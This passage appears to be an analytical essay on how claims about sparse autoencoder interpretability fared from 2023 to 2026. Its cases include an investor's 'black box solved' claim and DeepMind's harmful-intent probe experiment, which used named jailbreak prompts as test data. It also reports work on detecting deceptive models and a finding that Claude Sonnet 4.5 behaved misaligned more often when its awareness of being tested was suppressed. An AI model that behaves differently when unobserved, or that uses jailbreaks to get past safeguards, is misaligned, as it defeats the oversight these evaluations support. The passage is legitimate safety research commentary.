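The claim doesn't seem to have persuaded the Lords. It addressed a concern the committee had raised in its call for evidence, where it complained that the "black box" nature of machine learning made it hard to know why a model did something or what it might do next. In its report, the committee cited Andreessen Horowitz on market power and on the danger that large AI companies would capture their regulators. But it still listed "difficulties for interpreting black-box processes" among the reasons for uncertainty about using language models in high-stakes areas, based on evidence from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, the Royal Statistical Society and others.

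### Did Anthropic's publicity lead to the claim?

In the May 2024 post that raised the charge of safety washing, Stephen Casper wrote that the way Anthropic promoted its research seemed to have led to claims like the investors'. Some commenters replied that only the investors were at fault. One thought the investment firm had lied to major governments and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Another participant replied that it was still somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, in case hostile readers misused their words, though this would be a burden and might not be worth it.

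The timing is the main evidence for Casper's view, but the date of the Lords submission needs checking. The committee's deadline was 5 September 2023, a month before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. If the firm had met that deadline, the paper could not have inspired the sentence.

The firm's submission almost certainly missed the inquiry's deadline. It is number 114 in the written evidence. Number 113, from OpenAI, is dated 5 December 2023, and number 115, from OpenUK, is dated 13 November. OpenAI's text mentions the custom versions of ChatGPT it had launched that November, so it was written after the deadline, and the committee was clearly accepting late evidence. The two neighboring submissions are out of date order, so the numbers can't date the firm's submission precisely, but November or December is by far the most likely time. That also fits *If Anyone Builds It*, which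 places the British statement after the letter to Biden.

| Date | Event | Days from Anthropic's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | Andreessen publishes an essay arguing that AI will save the world | 120 before |
| 5 September | Deadline for evidence to the Lords | 29 before |
| 4 October | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* | 0 |
| 16 October | Andreessen publishes the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | 12 after |
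| 24 October | Andreessen's statement to the Senate forum | 20 after |
| 3 November | The letter to Biden is public | 30 after |
| 13 November to 5 December | Dates on the submissions numbered next to the firm's | 40 to 62 after |

All three documents therefore probably came after the paper, and the first came soon enough for "recent advances" to refer to it. A technology investor could easily have seen Anthropic's announcement and Olah's thread about it. The announcement about millions of concepts came in May 2024, too late to have influenced any of these statements.

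But the order of events can't show that one caused another. None of the three statements mentions a paper, a company or a method. Cunningham and colleagues had also reported that autumn that SAEs could resolve superposition, and the drafters may have had something else in mind. They may have confused a model that anyone can download with a model that people understand. McNamara, who says he signed the letter, calls open-source AI a "beacon of transparency" in his summary but doesn't mention any advance in interpretability.

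At most, the SAE results gave the firm a new argument for its existing opposition to regulation, which didn't come from Anthropic. In June, Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that Andreessen wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI, and the October manifesto denounced efforts to regulate technology in general.

Perhaps the firm wanted an answer to the black box objection and took that autumn's interpretability news to be one. If so, Casper is right that the publicity mattered, and the commenters are right to blame the firm. Anthropic had studied a one-layer model and said that a large engineering problem remained. Calling the black box problem "solved" went beyond what Anthropic had said, and the firm had access to people who could have told it so.

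### The policy debate of 2024

On 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) set out Andreessen Horowitz's view of the bill. The bill would have applied to models above certain thresholds of computing power and cost, required developers to certify facts about a model's safety before training it, and made them legally liable for what others did with it. This liability would have been especially awkward for open models, which anyone can modify.

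These provisions gave both sides a reason to care how well developers understood their models, because a developer who could read a model's reasoning would find it much easier to certify the model as safe. But the firm's letter of 2 August to Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, opened with arguments that don't depend on any view of SAEs. a16z (2024) argued that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment, weaken America's lead and create unnecessary obstacles for a competitive industry.

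The black box claim was meant to make safety rules look unnecessary. In this debate, *Lies and deception* cited it as an earlier case of the firm misleading a government to avoid regulation, alongside a claim about SB 1047 that Wiener called "categorically false".

Anthropic's information sheet for businesses was more careful and said that the research was not yet practical. The Lords' report, more careful still, called interpretability a major area of research, along with error correction and several others, and said that some improvements were highly likely within three years. That forecast has held up well, though Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper and Nanda, still listed many open problems in January 2025.

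California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In December, a16z partner Martin Casado urged governments to base AI policy on evidence instead of "existential angst" (Casado, 2024). By that standard, his firm should have withdrawn its 2023 claim from the record once he admitted it was false.

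## Which expectations researchers withdrew and which they kept

Some researchers were much more open than the investors about which of their expectations had failed. The Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope gave the fullest account. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at a safety task, and that the team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. Anthropic did not draw that conclusion. Its researchers had moved on from plain SAEs to circuit tracing, and in April its chief executive announced a target for 2027.

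### What the DeepMind team had hoped for

The most ambitious hope was that an SAE's features would be the one true set of concepts the model uses. By March 2025, Smith and colleagues thought existing SAEs fell far short of this, and they weren't sure such a set existed. As a check, they suggested typing a sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. They said the features that become active don't quite fit a crisp description.

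A more modest hope was that an imperfect account of a model would still be good enough to explain a strange failure, or to show that a model was only pretending to accept its training. The team reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with problems this hard, they should already make possible something that was difficult without them. So the team looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and seemed to suit SAEs.

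The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they expected a probe limited to a few readable features to pick up fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary probe, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

A request counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get a model past its safeguards. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The test on unfamiliar prompts used different sources and different tricks:

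| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), requests that only look harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Two role-play prompts, the "AIM" prompt and a string of adversarial text | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |

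The data consisted of 4,046 training examples, 1,014 familiar examples for checking the result, and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature was much worse and could not fit the training examples. Probes that combined roughly 5 to 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

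Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activations, which removed the limit on the number of features. Compared with a probe on the raw activations, its AUC was less than 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, at about 0.95. At that AUC, the probe would score a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the raw activations. The reconstruction apparently lacked some of the information that a probe needs for unfamiliar prompts.

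### A second attempt with chat data

After the disappointing scores, the team wondered whether they had tested SAEs fairly. They had trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on the chat model's activations, but on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages. That text included none of the model's own replies, so the SAEs might have missed features that matter only in conversation.

The team therefore trained some SAEs from scratch on real chat data and briefly trained existing ones further on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and the extra training closed about half the gap to the linear probe. On the reconstruction test, it reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts only from 0.048 to 0.039. Neither resetting some features so they could learn new concepts nor adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made a clear difference. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their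 setup might have been too noisy to show small improvements. They recommended giving an SAE trained on ordinary text a little extra training on chat, which takes less compute than training one from scratch.

The SAEs did help in preparing the data. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and other giveaways before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly favored it. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found that an ordinary probe can also lead researchers to this kind of flaw in a dataset.

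### When a better score hides the problem

In the post, Smith and colleagues also questioned how researchers score SAEs. The usual interpretability score averages over features, giving each one equal weight however often it is active. They imagine an SAE in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a few unreadable features do nearly all the reconstruction. This SAE would get an excellent average because the readable features far outnumber the unreadable ones. Weighting each feature by how often it is active corrects for this.

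The researchers then tried to remove features that are active on more than about 10% of tokens, which are often uninterpretable. Gemma Scope's sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active features, so it is the same for two features that are each active on 10% of tokens as for one active on 19% and another on 1%. Adding a term based on squared frequency penalizes the uneven pair more, since 0.19² + 0.01² is about 0.036 and 0.1² + 0.1² is 0.02.

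The new penalty removed most of the very frequent features, and the weighted scores tended to improve, though reconstruction got slightly worse. The team still didn't know whether the new SAEs were better. The frequent features might have been meaningful in a way nobody had worked out, or the penalty might have split each one into several rarer features that were just as hard to interpret.

### Why the team changed its priorities

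Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing result was disheartening but would not have changed their plans by itself. Around the same time, Kantamneni and colleagues had found little benefit from SAE probes, *AxBench* had found SAEs weak at steering, and another group had found them weak at removing knowledge from a model. A single failure may only mean that the task does not suit SAEs, but Smith's team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks on which they beat simpler methods. Most of the successes the team knew of were in narrow settings, such as recognizing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

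The team decided to deprioritize basic SAE research "for the moment". It suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and was similarly pessimistic about related methods such as transcoders. It still planned to use SAEs to explore mysterious failures and find faults in datasets, and saw some promise in using them to audit models and suggest hypotheses about text. It thought further SAE research was worthwhile if people studied specific defects instead of pursuing better reconstruction, and praised Matryoshka SAEs as an example.

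Smith and colleagues were less sure why the SAEs had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAEs might instead have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. They might also have represented accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few features would not steer it toward the real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

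### Objections to the test

One commenter thought the test was unfair because it started from a human definition of harm. The model might have its own, slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that found this concept would be working correctly, but it would score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter thought a fairer test would be to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

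Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, similarly objected that even if an SAE broke the activations down perfectly, a probe using a few of its features might not handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary probe. He concluded that the experiment tested a theory about which classifiers generalize well, not whether SAEs work. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that many results had changed his mind, but that people cared about detecting harmful intent and the size of the gap still counted against SAEs.

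Marks's objection is convincing for the probes that used a few features, and Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether an ideal SAE should win. But the objection doesn't explain the reconstruction result. A reconstruction that was missing nothing would have matched the activations, so a probe trained on it would have done equally well.

Marks had never expected SAEs to be complete and thought that rough interpretability could already be useful. His example was SHIFT, a method in which people look through the features a classifier relies on and remove those related to something irrelevant, such as gender when the classifier is guessing people's professions. SHIFT works even without labeled examples that separate gender from profession, which a probe would need. Marks acknowledged that deleting certain words also did well on that task, so the task was easier than he had thought.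 He agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features had good reason to be disappointed.

### Olah's position and the route to circuits

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published its circuit tracing work. In a thread about it that day, Chris Olah still wrote of "SAEs resolving this barrier", meaning the barrier superposition had put between researchers and a model's circuits. FAR.AI also published *White-box Methods for AI Control* that day, a conversation in which Nanda and Josh Clymer discussed the waning enthusiasm for SAEs.

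These positions conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind team had asked whether SAEs do a particular job better than a simpler tool, while Olah was interested in what SAEs make it possible to study next. A probe for harmful intent gives researchers one direction, for a concept they already had in mind. To trace how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, they need a large set of parts that they did not choose in advance, because they may not have thought to look for Texas. SAE features can provide those parts even if they do worse than probes in every comparison.

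But the defects the DeepMind team worried about also matter for circuits. If another feature has absorbed a concept, a step may be missing from the graph or mislabeled. Anthropic had also replaced SAEs with cross-layer transcoders for this work, so the result is stronger evidence for learned features in general than for the SAEs of 2024. After seeing the new work, Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

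### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei was much more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that recent progress, especially on circuits and on using interpretability to test models, had made him feel that "we are on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". The long-term aim was a kind of brain scan with a high chance of finding a model's problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

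This was a goal, and the essay's forecast was slower. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The slower timeline matters because he also thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He thought AI companies were in a race between understanding their models and making them more capable.

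Amodei's essay described SAEs as the step that had made circuits possible. It reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a figure that must include dead features. But Amodei also wrote that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them. This stated the shortfall more plainly than the company's May 2024 announcement had.

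Amodei thought interpretability was still too undeveloped for a law to specify which tests companies should run, and wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices instead. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, presented interpretability as a success that made safety rules unnecessary.

### Nanda's later positions

Nanda's doubts seem to have started well before the DeepMind post. *Neel Nanda*, his profile at the research training program MATS, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024 and also mentions his growing optimism about practical uses. DeepMind released Gemma Scope at the end of July 2024, and he may have changed his mind months before he said so publicly in 2025.

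Writing in a personal capacity in May, Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems by any method, including testing a model's behavior. Nanda still wanted people to work on interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards that might catch what the others missed.

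This directly challenges the idea of interpretability as a "test set for safety", at least for the most capable future systems. A central difficulty is that researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether there is none or whether they missed it. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested a way around this. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Someone replied that an SAE's reconstruction might "smuggle in lots of things", for example through the exact strengths of features or through features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. Another commenter thought that no existing explanation accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

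Nanda went further in the September 2025 interview with Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours. The introduction describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as a boring technique that works. He was still hopeful about less ambitious uses of interpretability and thought it had already been useful for safety.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which set out the Google DeepMind team's new program, advised researchers to choose a concrete task connected to safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress by whether they solved the task. The team applied this standard to its own work and concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. It had spent much of that year improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how a given improvement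 would affect anything people wanted to do with an SAE.

Google DeepMind's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, its rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to roughly 8%. According to DeepMind, the researchers suppressed this awareness best with a direction they had calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The DeepMind team said that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

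It still described SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Its examples included features that distinguish people and places the model recognizes from those it doesn't. It also mentioned one study as a possible exception to the poor results on known concepts. In that study, SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

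Critics also objected to the new program. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and worried that demanding quick results would steer people away from important science. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh thought researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". The DeepMind team had anticipated part of this concern. It warned that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly announce their lies, and it wanted some researchers to continue basic science.

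### Goodfire's case for optimism

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, defended the larger ambition in 2025, arguing in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers should eventually be able to trace a model's faults to their causes and fix them with "surgical edits". It presented SAEs as evidence that models contain many concepts people can understand, and as one of several methods that improve with more computing power. It also estimated that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, so slow progress might only mean that few people had tried.

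SAEs were held back because researchers couldn't reliably tell whether a feature was right, even though they could already run any experiment they liked on a model. That freedom to experiment was the best argument for optimism about SAEs, and Joshua Batson of Anthropic had relied on it. A commenter on Nanda's May post, who had worked in neuroscience, similarly argued that easier experiments would not have solved that field's deepest problems.

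Goodfire had a commercial interest in optimism, though it also wrote that "success is not guaranteed". In a later post on designing models intentionally, it kept the aim of breaking models into meaningful parts but said it was not attached to any particular technique. SAEs could therefore fail without the company having to give up its larger claim.

### The 2026 version of "Scaling Monosemanticity"

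An arXiv version of "Scaling Monosemanticity" appeared in May 2026, two years after the original web page. It adds an abstract, which ends with the limitations that the set of features is incomplete and that Templeton and colleagues "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". The 2024 introduction warned readers not to conclude too much from features about deception, but they had to read much further to learn how incomplete the set was.

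The introduction and the passages on safety and limitations are otherwise the same. In them, the team still warns that a feature's effects might differ from what the text that activates it suggests, and says it had seen no evidence of this, but Anthropic had found such evidence in a steering test in October 2024. The new version is still dated May 2024, so it is best read as a reissue of the old paper with a more cautious summary.

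The companies' use of SAEs fits their stated positions fairly well. Anthropic was still using them in 2026 to examine new models before release, alongside newer methods such as natural language autoencoders. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 22 December 2025, three weeks after announcing its new program, but the team had always said it would keep SAEs as a tool. OpenAI had less to withdraw because it had promised less in 2024.

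### What became of each expectation

In the table, "withdrawn" means people who had held an expectation, or signed a statement of it, openly said that it was wrong or had failed. "Quiet change" means they later wrote or acted differently without taking back what they had said.

| Expectation | Who stated it, and when | Outcome | By whom, when and in what words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs will find a model's one true set of concepts | The DeepMind team, among others, by 2024 | Withdrawn | Smith and colleagues, March 2025: "SAEs in their current form are far from achieving this" |
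| SAEs will make interpretability much easier in general | The DeepMind team, 2024 | Withdrawn | Smith and colleagues, March 2025: "unlikely to be a magic bullet" |
| Probes using a few SAE features will cope better with unfamiliar data | The DeepMind team, before its experiment | Withdrawn | Google DeepMind, December 2025: "by and large seems to have been false" |
| SAEs will make it easier to steer against abstract concepts | The DeepMind team, by its own later account of 2024 | Withdrawn | Google DeepMind, December 2025: "SAEs did not beat steering" |
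| Researchers can completely reverse-engineer a model | The DeepMind team, before 2025 | Withdrawn as the team's goal | Google DeepMind, December 2025: "give up on the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering" |
| The next big obstacle is "engineering rather than science" | Anthropic, October 2023 | Quiet change | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024: some challenges "require novel research to address" |
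| Steering with features might make models less biased | Anthropic, May 2024 | Scaled back openly | Anthropic, October 2024: "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes" |
| SAEs remove superposition as a barrier | Olah, October 2023 and May 2024 | Still held in March 2025 | Olah: "SAEs resolving this barrier" |
| Anthropic has found millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic, May 2024 | Still held, with a clearer caveat | Amodei, April 2025: "only a small fraction of what is probably there" |
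| Interpretability will detect deception and other dangers | Anthropic, May 2024 | Still held, with a target of 2027 | Amodei, April 2025: "reliably detect most model problems" |
| Methods such as SAEs can make models understandable | Goodfire, 2025 | Still held, with less emphasis on SAEs | Goodfire, later: "not attached to any individual technique" |
| The black box problem is solved | Andreessen Horowitz and its co-signatories, autumn 2023 | Withdrawn by two people, with no known correction to either government | Casado, when pressed; Carmack: "clearly incorrect" |
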